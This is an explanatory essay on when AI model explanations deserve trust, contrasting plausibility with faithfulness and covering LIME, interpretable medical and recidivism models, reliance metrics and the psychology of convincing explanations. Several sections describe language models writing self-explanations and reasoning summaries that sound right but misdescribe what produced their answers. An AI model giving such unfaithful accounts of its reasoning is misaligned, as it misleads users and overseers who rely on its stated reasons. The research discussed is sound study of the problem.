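# Trust in AI model explanations: plausibility versus evidence from tests

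## What it means to trust a model's explanation

An explanation of an AI model's output is any account of why the model produced it. Separate software may generate the explanation by analysing the model from outside, or the model may write it, as a chatbot does when a user asks for reasons. People use explanations to decide whether to act on an output, but calling an explanation "good" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. An explanation can sound sensible but misdescribe what produced the output, and it can describe the model's workings accurately even when the output is wrong.

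In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave language models short descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient had heart disease. The descriptions included details such as the type of chest pain, blood pressure, cholesterol, heart trace and age. The paper's illustration shows two patients whose records differ only in age. The model answers yes for one and no for the other, so age must have changed the answer, and an accurate explanation would have to mention it.

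Suppose a doctor submits a record of this kind for a 68-year-old man. The model outputs "heart disease" and a one-sentence explanation that the patient's age determined the prediction. The doctor knows that heart disease becomes more common with age, so the explanation sounds right to her, but she still has to work out how much to trust it.

### The kinds of explanation

A feature attribution would give the doctor a score for each item in the record instead of a sentence. Age might count strongly towards the diagnosis, and normal cholesterol against it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one widely used method, LIME, and illustrated it with a model that diagnoses flu, where sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the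 input with some parts missing, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The weights in the fitted sum are the explanation. The fitting procedure penalises both mismatch with the model's behaviour near that input and complexity of the explanation, so a short, readable list may be less accurate.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's answer. An example is "If this man had been 45, with everything else the same, the output would have been 'no heart disease'." The doctor can check that claim by submitting the record with the age changed to 45.

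The sentence about age in the example is a self-explanation, a reason that a language model writes for its own answer. A system may generate the reason before the answer, after it, or together with it (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). Self-explanations can also imitate the other forms of explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes language models listing the words that mattered most to their own answers, or writing their own counterfactuals, such as that a review calling a film "boring" would have counted as positive with "great" in its place. Such a list looks much like LIME's output, but the model writes it as text, without LIME's altered copies and fitting.

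Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text before the answer. Users seldom see the whole trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of the trace, which is itself an account of the model's reasoning.

Finally, researchers can describe a model's internals, for example by tracing the diagnosis to a component that becomes active when a record mentions old age. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such work is too complex for people without advanced expertise, and that attribution methods require so much computation that their use on the largest models is limited. Self-explanations take little computation and anyone can read them, which partly explains why they are the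 kind the public mostly sees.

### Plausibility, coherence and faithfulness

The standard terms for judging explanations come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many authors either conflated the two or never stated which one they were evaluating.

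Coherence is a narrower idea that later writers usually treat as part of plausibility. It concerns how well the parts of an explanation fit one another and what the reader already believes. Agarwal and colleagues define a plausible explanation as one that is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. The doctor's sentence about age is coherent in this sense because it agrees with what she learned in medical school, but her training taught her about hearts and nothing about this model.

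Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human judgment should not be used to test faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by reading an explanation whether it matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing inputs, reasoning text or internals and observing the output. Faithfulness matters most when a reader takes the explanation to be the real basis for the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons for it. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind in this situation.

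Evidence that an explanation helps people make better decisions does not establish that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the reasons for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept the correct answers more readily and make better decisions. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any of its answers.

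They also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They wanted faithfulness to be judged by degree, for particular tasks or regions of the input. The sentence about age might describe the model well for patients over 60 and badly for younger ones, and a hospital would want to know for which patients it holds.

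### Right and wrong answers, faithful and unfaithful reasons

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer, which is a separate question from whether the answer is right about the patient. This gives four possible cases, and the doctor reads the same sentence about age in all of them.

| | Age did decide the output | Something else decided it |
|---|---|---|
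| The man has heart disease | Right answer, faithful explanation. The doctor treats a sick patient and has a true belief about the model. | Right answer, unfaithful explanation. She treats a sick patient but will misjudge how the model handles the next one. |
| The man is healthy | Wrong answer, faithful explanation. She can see that age outweighed a reassuring record, and overrule the output. | Wrong answer, unfaithful explanation. If she makes allowance for age, she corrects a mistake the model did not make. |

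Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can come with an explanation that faithfully reflects the reasoning behind it. An engineer needs such an explanation to repair the mistake. A right answer with an unfaithful explanation can go unnoticed because it does no harm to this patient. Suppose the type of chest pain decided the output, but the doctor believes that age did. She will wrongly expect the model to clear a man of 40 with the same pain.

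### The answer, the explanation and the model

"Trusting the AI" can therefore mean at least three things. The doctor trusts the answer if she is willing to treat this man based on it. She trusts the explanation if she believes that age decided the output. She trusts the model if she would let it screen the clinic's next thousand patients.

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trust in a single prediction from trust in a model, and gave an example of the difference. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it was right on 94% of messages outside its training data. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. It would have been reasonable to trust the classifier's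 prediction for another message from the same collection, but foolish to use it on other writing about religion.

People also distinguish an answer from the reasons behind it, at least when values are at stake. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people the replies of three AI advisors to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. The first advisor recommended what the participant's values favoured but gave other reasons. The second argued from the participant's values to the opposite recommendation. The third matched the participant on both. When choosing whom to ask for advice, people most often picked the advisor that shared their reasons but disagreed with their decision, in 40% of choices. They were warier of advisors with a larger role. For new tasks, they chose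 no advisor 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. Dilemmas like these have no correct answer, so the study cannot establish whether the preference was wise. But the results suggest that people who agree with an answer may not accept the reasons for it.

### Stated trust and reliance

What people report about a system can differ from what they do with its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. A person may have a low opinion of a system but have to use it anyway, or may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them.

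Questionnaires on trust can be badly misleading about whether people follow an AI's advice. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people judged factual claims with AI support. Across all participants, those who reported more trust followed the AI's verdicts more often, with a moderate correlation of 0.43. Within each of the three groups, which saw different explanations or none, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), though the middle figure was too weak to distinguish from zero. The positive overall figure must therefore come from differences between the groups. People with less trust might follow the AI more often because they check its verdicts and end up agreeing with the correct ones, as one participant's remark suggests: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

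Reported confidence has the same weakness. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 with the answer, then rose to 3.81 with the explanation. If the researchers had measured only confidence, they would have wrongly concluded that the explanation improved people's performance.

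### Measuring calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the model is right and low where it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need to know the correct answers and to count right and wrong outputs separately. Acceptance of right answers is the share of the model's correct outputs that a person goes along with. Acceptance of wrong answers is the same share for incorrect outputs, and it measures overreliance. Error recovery, as Cohen and colleagues define it, is the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects and replaces with the correct answer; where there are several options, rejecting a wrong answer is only half the job. False trust, in the definition of Palod and colleagues, looks back from the person's decisions:

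False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

An invented case shows how one of these measures can improve while another gets worse. A model gives 100 yes-or-no answers about heart disease, and 60 are right. Without explanations, doctors accept 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 85% and 65%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
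|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 60 | 42 | 51 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 40 | 16 | 26 |
| All answers accepted | 58 | 77 |
| Error recovery | 24 of 40 (60%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| False trust | 16 of 58 (28%) | 26 of 77 (34%) |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 66 | 65 |

The doctors' agreement with the model rises from 58 to 77 answers, but they make one fewer correct decision. They gain nine correct decisions by accepting more of the model's right answers and lose ten by accepting more of its wrong ones. A software vendor could still present the higher agreement as a success.

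The result also depends on how accurate the model is. With the same acceptance rates, the explanations would make no difference to the number of correct decisions if 62.5% of the answers were right. At 90%, they would raise correct decisions from 69 to 80, although the doctors would be just as bad at spotting errors. Any explanation that pushes people towards agreement therefore looks more helpful when the model is accurate. Palod and colleagues guarded against this by showing each participant four correct and four incorrect answers to hard exam problems.

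Agreement is also a flawed measure because a person may have reached the same answer without help. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Researchers can then count how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people whose first answer was right kept it despite incorrect advice.

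Figures from Palod and colleagues illustrate why no single measure is enough to judge whether explanations help. People who saw only the model's answer accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. People who also read an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. Overreliance rose, but false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell from 47.3% to 43.9% because acceptance of right answers grew faster. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing. Measured by the share of correct judgments, however, which rose from 53.8% to 58.3%, the explanations helped modestly. Each group had only 25 people, so the evidence for either interpretation is weak.

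## Three views of what should earn trust

A doctor who receives a diagnosis and a reason for it could decide how far to trust the model in one of three ways. She could compare the reason with what she knows about hearts. She could change the patient's record and check whether the output changes as the reason implies it should. Or she could ignore the reason and check how often the model has been right about patients like hers. Each approach has serious defenders, who disagree mainly about what the other two would miss.

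### Judging a model by its reasons

Ribeiro and colleagues based their case for LIME on the argument that someone who understands the reasoning behind a model's prediction can use their knowledge of the field to accept or reject the prediction. A doctor, for example, knows a great deal about illness that isn't in the model's training data, but she can use that knowledge to judge the model only if she learns what it relied on.

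The best-known experiment in "Why Should I Trust You?" used photographs of wolves and huskies. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations, which marked the parts of each picture that had counted towards the output, and answered the questions again.

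| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as something it might be using | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

In this experiment, explanations lowered trust in a classifier that deserved none, so they don't always make people more credulous. But the experiment was small and had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Every student judged a bad classifier, so nobody could have rejected a good one by mistake.

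Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to a fair test with the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". They trained a second version after removing many of the words that would be useless outside the newsgroups. This cleaned version did worse on newsgroup messages kept out of training, at 88.6% against the original's 94%, but better on 1,638 web pages about Christianity and atheism, at 69.0% against 57.3%. Anyone choosing by the newsgroup score would have picked the version that did worse on the web pages. People recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts, compared explanations from both versions and were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages. Other recruits improved the original classifier by removing words that looked irrelevant to them, in three rounds that took under 11 minutes in total.

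Defenders of this view most often cite a case from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the mid-1990s tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of patients they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each item in the record a single weight. (The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived.) But another program, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

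The rule described a true pattern. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have put asthmatic patients in danger.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the pattern too. They knew how to remove it, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other such patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually prompt care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, despite its lower score. It also treated asthma as protective, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

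Caruana and colleagues went back to data on 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of readable model. It adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve or chart that a doctor can inspect, and a few of them combine two items. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)) turns the total into a probability of death. At age 86, the model adds 0.35 to the total, which would raise a 10% risk to about 13.6%. The model scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and two methods that are much harder to read. Asthma again lowered the risk score, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

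Most of the curves they discuss agreed with medical knowledge. For instance, risk was higher for patients with high levels of urea nitrogen in the blood, which doctors read as a possible sign of kidney damage or heart failure. It is reasonable to treat such agreement as evidence that the model is sound, provided that sound models produce it more often than unsound ones:

strength of the evidence = P(explanation fits expert knowledge, if the model is sound) ÷ P(explanation fits expert knowledge, if it is unsound)

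In an invented example, experts find 90% of explanations sensible when the model is sound and 30% when it is unsound, so the ratio is 3. An expert who starts out 50% confident that a model is sound should be 75% confident after reading a sensible explanation. If she would find 90% of explanations sensible in both cases, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 50%. The ratio is probably high for the pneumonia model, because its curves are the model itself and anyone can see a dangerous pattern in them. It would be close to 1 for a chatbot that could write a sensible reason for any answer.

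Expert knowledge also has to fit the purpose. Caruana's (2022) talk slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, described the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before being used to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know who will die with normal hospital care, and asthmatic patients who receive that care really are at lower risk.

Some defenders of this view accept that a good reason can raise trust even when the answer is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on an image network whose top label for a picture of an acoustic guitar was "electric guitar". The explanation highlighted the fretboard, and they thought this should increase trust in the network because the mistake was reasonable. That may be sound advice for someone deciding whether to adopt the network, but it is risky for someone deciding whether to accept that answer.

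### Treating an explanation as a hypothesis

An explanation can fit everything an expert knows and still be false of the model. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that researchers had often relied on intuition where they should have checked. Their main example was the saliency map, a feature attribution for images that shows which parts of a picture mattered most, often as a heatmap. Other researchers had replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. Many maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network. People naturally look at edges, so the maps seemed right to them, but in the terms used above, this evidence had a strength of about 1.

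Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to treat an explanation as a hypothesis about the model, and to state in advance what result would refute it. They also ranked hypotheses from very weak to strong, using the example of single components in a network that respond to a particular feature. Applied to the doctor's model, their scale would look like this:

| Strength | Hypothesis about the model |
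|---|---|
| Very weak | Age is fundamental to how it works. |
| Weak | It has a component that becomes active when the patient is old. |
| Average | Switching that component off makes its diagnoses less accurate. |
| Strong | Switching it off reduces accuracy for older patients in proportion to how strongly it responds to age. If many components represent age jointly, removing the joint pattern does more damage than removing any one of them. |

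No result could refute the claim that age is "fundamental". Finding a component that responds to age would confirm the weak hypothesis even if the component had no effect on the diagnosis. In one case, researchers found a component in a language network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Others later switched it off, and the network still labeled texts almost as well as before. The strong hypothesis predicts the size of an effect and includes a rival hypothesis, so one experiment can support one hypothesis over the other.

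Leavitt and Morcos valued intuition as the source of good hypotheses, but they advised researchers to be more sceptical of an explanation the more intuitive it feels. This is nearly the opposite of treating plausibility as evidence.

Passing one test may not be enough for an explanation to earn trust, because several hypotheses can predict the same result. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender, and uses the masculine "El doctor". Suppose a researcher finds a component that causes the masculine form. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the component might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Sentences like those in the training data fit both hypotheses, so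 the researcher has to test unusual ones, such as "The doctor is the man". Lee and colleagues therefore ask that claims about a model's internals be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable, so that they hold on new kinds of input and help researchers find failures before users do.

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, the philosophers Schuster and Boge (2025) describe what consistent explanations would look like. Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with, so Schuster and Boge propose comparing explanations with one another. Let z be one input together with the model's output, and z′ another such pair. E(z) is one method's explanation for z, F(z) is a second method's explanation for z in a comparable format, and d measures how much two explanations differ.

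| Requirement | Checking one method | Comparing two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Similar explanations where they should be similar | d(E(z), E(z′)) is small when z and z′ are close | d(E(z), F(z)) is small |
| Different explanations where they should differ | d(E(z), E(z′)) is large when z and z′ are far apart | d(E(z), F(z′)) is large when z and z′ are far apart |

Schuster and Boge want researchers to check each explanation method separately before comparing methods, since several bad methods can agree. Popular methods often fail these checks. In some studies, two widely used attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, rarely agreed.

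An explanation that fails the consistency test is unreliable, but Schuster and Boge concede that passing does not guarantee correctness. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments, and someone still has to decide what counts as "small" in each setting. Comparing methods also has a weakness. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) reports earlier critics' objection that low agreement between two methods counts against one only if the other is nearly perfect, since a good method could fail by disagreeing with a bad one.

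Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for using models simple enough to serve as their own explanation, which would avoid most of this testing. She is a computer scientist who has worked on models for medicine, criminal justice and electricity grids. She defines an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If it matched the original perfectly, people could use it instead, so any explanation still used alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

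A model can imitate a system's outputs perfectly without computing them the same way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could closely match the scores of a system that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin doesn't claim to know how COMPAS works, since its formula is a trade secret, but she argues that ProPublica's method could not establish what COMPAS used.

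Her alternative for the same task fits in a few lines. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information. A computer found the rules by looking for the lowest value of

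share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces errors by more than one percentage point.

Rudin calls it a myth that people must always give up accuracy to get a readable model. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful items such as age or blood pressure. In a project on New York's electricity grid, different methods varied by at most 1% in performance, but readable results helped her team correct faults in the data, which improved accuracy much more. The readable pneumonia model of 2015 also supports her. In the 1990s, however, the pneumonia researchers gave up a good deal of accuracy on one of their datasets because the readable methods of the time were worse. Ribeiro and colleagues had already pointed out that a score sheet with five or ten items is unsuitable for classifying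 text, and nobody has a readable substitute for a modern chatbot.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong also goes too far if it covers every kind of explanation. A counterfactual explanation such as "This man's output would have been different if he had been 45" can be completely true without imitating the rest of the model. A readable model protects patients only if somebody reads it. The logistic regression model had a visible weight that lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, but a person still had to notice it and know why it was dangerous.

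### Trusting measured performance

Doctors have given patients acetaminophen, also known as paracetamol, for decades without fully understanding how it works. They rely on clinical trials that show it to be effective. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with 49 authors, that people should come to rely on complex AI models in the same way. They treat a model's fitness for use as a practical question that testing can answer, and how it works as a scientific question that researchers can pursue in the meantime, as pharmacologists do with drugs.

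The paper is about explanations that software produces after the fact to win users' trust. It does not object to readable models where those perform well enough, and it accepts that attribution methods help developers find bugs. It agrees with Rudin that after-the-fact explanations are imperfect copies of a model, but it draws a different lesson for tasks where no readable model performs well enough. A faithful account of a large neural network would be too complicated for a doctor to follow, and an account simple enough to follow would leave out or distort what the network does. The doctor doesn't understand the model in either case, but the simple account may lead her to think she does.

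They also argue that even a correct explanation can mislead an expert, because she will take a description of the model as a description of the world. In a model that predicts which borrowers will fail to repay, age might be unrelated to repayment but distort another input that is related to it, such as the length of a borrower's credit history. The model could then use age to correct for the distortion, and an attribution method would rightly give age a high score. A loan officer reading that score would wrongly conclude that older or younger people are worse risks, or would dismiss a useful model because the role of age made no sense to her. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges a model by whether its reasons fit expert knowledge, because even a faithful explanation can lead to these mistakes.

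In other cases a correct explanation is merely useless. A radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram has to decide whether to order a biopsy. A good saliency map doesn't help her decide, because it only highlights the lesion she has already seen.

Afroogh and colleagues point out that people manage without accurate explanations from one another. Someone may say they chose a seat because it was comfortable or well lit when they chose it because they are right-handed. Others can still learn from experience whether that person's judgment is reliable. For AI, the paper proposes that qualified experts in each field test a model's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the models that perform consistently. Patients would then benefit from a certified model as they do from a prescription, by relying on professionals who have examined the evidence.

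The comparison with drugs sets a high standard, because a drug trial compares what happens to patients with and without the drug. A test set only measures how often a model is right about cases already recorded. The neural networks for pneumonia did very well on a test set but had not been through anything like a drug trial. The asthma pattern would have helped their scores, because the asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training data.

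A clinical trial was one of the project's goals, and the neural networks were strong candidates for it. The researchers decided that trying the networks on patients would be too dangerous because they could not understand how they worked. A trial might have revealed the problem, but possibly only after asthmatic patients had gone home and died. Caruana and colleagues add that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to get better data. So even people who would rely on a trial may need to know something about how a model works before they begin one. A defender of measured performance can reply that researchers could start cautiously, with a trial in which doctors see the model's output but don't act on it. That would be safer, but the doctors would still send asthmatic patients to intensive care, so the model would still appear to be right about them.

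Critics also say that a performance figure cannot show whether a model is right in an individual case. If a model is right about 90% of patients, the doctor still has to decide whether a particular patient is in the other 10%. Separate figures for patients of the same age, or for outputs of similar confidence, would narrow the question, but the doctor may know something about the patient that is not in the record. In Rudin's example from the courts, the COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to combine with the score. A judge who cannot see what went into the score doesn't know how far to adjust it and may not realise that the seriousness of the crime is missing, whereas the list of three rules would make the omission obvious.

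The other reply concerns people who are owed reasons. A patient can refuse a drug if she dislikes not knowing how it works, but a defendant refused bail or an applicant refused a loan has no such choice. They may want to argue that the decision was mistaken, which is hard to do if all they are given is an accuracy rate. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and Rudin discusses it as the source of a "right to an explanation". She adds that it is unclear whether such an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful.

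Because of that uncertainty, defenders of measured performance can fairly reply that a false reason does not help the defendant and may lead him to dispute something that had no bearing on the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who are otherwise hopeful that self-explanations can help people understand and contest decisions, agree that it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful one. The right to reasons therefore supports readable models or well-tested explanations, but gives little support to plausible explanations that nobody has checked.

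### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that experiments can establish, such as whether explanations help people catch errors. The husky study suggests they can, but Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians in which explanations did not help them recognise a biased model. The two results may be compatible. The students in the husky study were looking for a general flaw in a classifier and had ten examples to compare, while the clinicians had patients to diagnose. Explanations may help developers reject bad models without helping doctors reject bad answers, in which case Ribeiro and colleagues are right about choosing a model and Afroogh and colleagues are right about using one.

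Treating explanations as hypotheses depends on people drawing the right conclusions from tests. The doctor might change the patient's age to 45, see the output change as the explanation predicted, and conclude that she understands the model. But a single success is weak evidence if many other explanations predicted it too, as with the translation of "doctor". She could then trust the model more than if she hadn't tested it. Testing is worth doing in practice only if it raises trust in good models and lowers trust in bad ones when testers have limited time and choose their own cases.

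Researchers also dispute whether anyone can measure faithfulness reliably. Chaszczewicz describes a long argument over attention weights, numbers inside many language models that determine how much each word contributes at a given step. One team found that very different weights often led to nearly the same output, and concluded that the weights do not explain it. Another replied that altering the weights separately for each input did not produce a working alternative model, and that the experiments had not settled the matter. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that chatbots are harder still to test, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input, and removing a comma can change an answer. A researcher who deletes a word and sees a new answer can't be sure that the word's meaning was responsible. If these problems can't be solved, testing explanations cannot justify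 trust in the models that the public uses most, and the case for relying on performance becomes much stronger.

That case depends on what performance figures miss. Lee and colleagues observe that two models can behave identically in tests even when one uses a sound method and the other a fragile shortcut. The difference between the newsgroup classifiers showed only when Ribeiro and colleagues tested them on web pages collected from elsewhere. Someone who trusts measured performance can fairly say that the web pages were also a performance test, and a better one than the original. But it is hard to know which better test to run. Schuster and Boge ask how anyone can judge when the evidence from testing is sufficient and varied enough. A readable model or a faithful explanation can suggest what to check, as the rule about asthma did.

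## Why explanations that hang together are believed

A doctor who reads that her patient's age determined an AI model's heart diagnosis may feel that she understands the model. But the explanation would be just as easy to read, and would fit her existing beliefs about hearts just as well, if the model had ignored age. Psychologists began studying why people accept poor explanations long before AI models could write them. More recently, researchers have altered AI explanations and measured how people's trust changed.

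### The feeling of understanding

In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work and rated their understanding again, this time lower. They had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) reviews the experiment and the studies that followed it.

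Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and adults, and for the effects of government policies as well as everyday devices. Its causes are less certain. Gaviria and Corredor had found a larger illusion for topics people felt they ought to know about, but they did not reproduce that result in a 2024 experiment with 262 students. Giving students a memory task and a time limit while they rated their understanding also had no direct effect. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. If so, some of the illusion comes from how people interpret the question.

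Expertise does not necessarily protect people from overestimating their understanding. In one experiment that Gaviria and Corredor review, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their field of study, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. A doctor might therefore be more prone to this illusion when an explanation is about medicine.

These experiments measured what people thought they could explain, whereas an AI user receives an explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. AI users also rarely have to write out the mechanism in their own words, the step that lowered people's ratings of their understanding in the original experiment.

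### Empty reasons, easy reading and length

People sometimes respond to the form of a reason without paying much attention to its content. In a 1978 experiment, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the person said "because I have to make copies", which is no real reason. But with 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none (24% agreed in both cases), while 42% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. In a partial replication reported in 1985, Folkes found that people's agreement to small requests depended on whether the asker could have avoided the problem, which suggests they did consider what the reason meant.

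Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to AI in 2019. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) reports that Eiband's team found explanations containing no information could affect trust about as much as real ones. The photocopier results suggest that this may not hold when a mistake would have serious consequences.

Ease of reading also affects what people believe. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easily readable statements true. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and it can be a useful signal. As Gaviria and Corredor explain, people expect to remember less of what they find hard to process, and they are usually right. But a clearly written statement about a model can still be false.

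Longer explanations also tend to be more convincing. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A person usually has to know more about a subject to write more about it, so length may be a reasonable cue with human writers. But a language model can produce another paragraph whether or not its answer is right. *The Flatland Fallacy* points out that simplistic explanations can also give people a feeling of understanding, so length isn't essential to the effect.

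### Agreement with what the reader knows

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) separated an explanation's faithfulness from its fit with expert knowledge. The study showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students chest X-rays of patients with either pneumonia or a collapsed lung. A heatmap marked the area that supposedly mattered most to a model, either the diseased part of the lung or an irrelevant area. Participants also saw a faithfulness score, supposedly the share of slightly altered images on which the explanation reproduced the model's output. It was either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). The researchers had invented the models, heatmaps and scores, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

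Participants rated each model from −2 (reject it) to +2 (recommend it). The table gives the average change in their ratings.

| Change to the explanation | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap moved to the diseased area, high faithfulness score | +0.23 | +1.81 |
| Heatmap moved to the diseased area, low faithfulness score | 0 | +1.11 |
| Faithfulness score raised, heatmap on the diseased area | +0.32 | +0.82 |
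| Faithfulness score raised, heatmap on an irrelevant area | +0.09 | +0.11 |

The doctors cared mainly about where the heatmap was. That makes sense if the heatmap is faithful, because a model that relies on the wrong part of the lung is suspect. But a score of 0.05 means the heatmap reveals almost nothing about the model, so its position should hardly have affected their ratings. They still rated the model 1.11 points higher when the heatmap was in the right place.

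People needed very little expertise to show this pattern. Han and colleagues taught the students to tell male monarch butterflies from female ones and ran the same test with butterfly pictures. The students' ratings now rose by 1.5 or 1.05 points, depending on the faithfulness score, when the heatmap marked the features they had just learned about.

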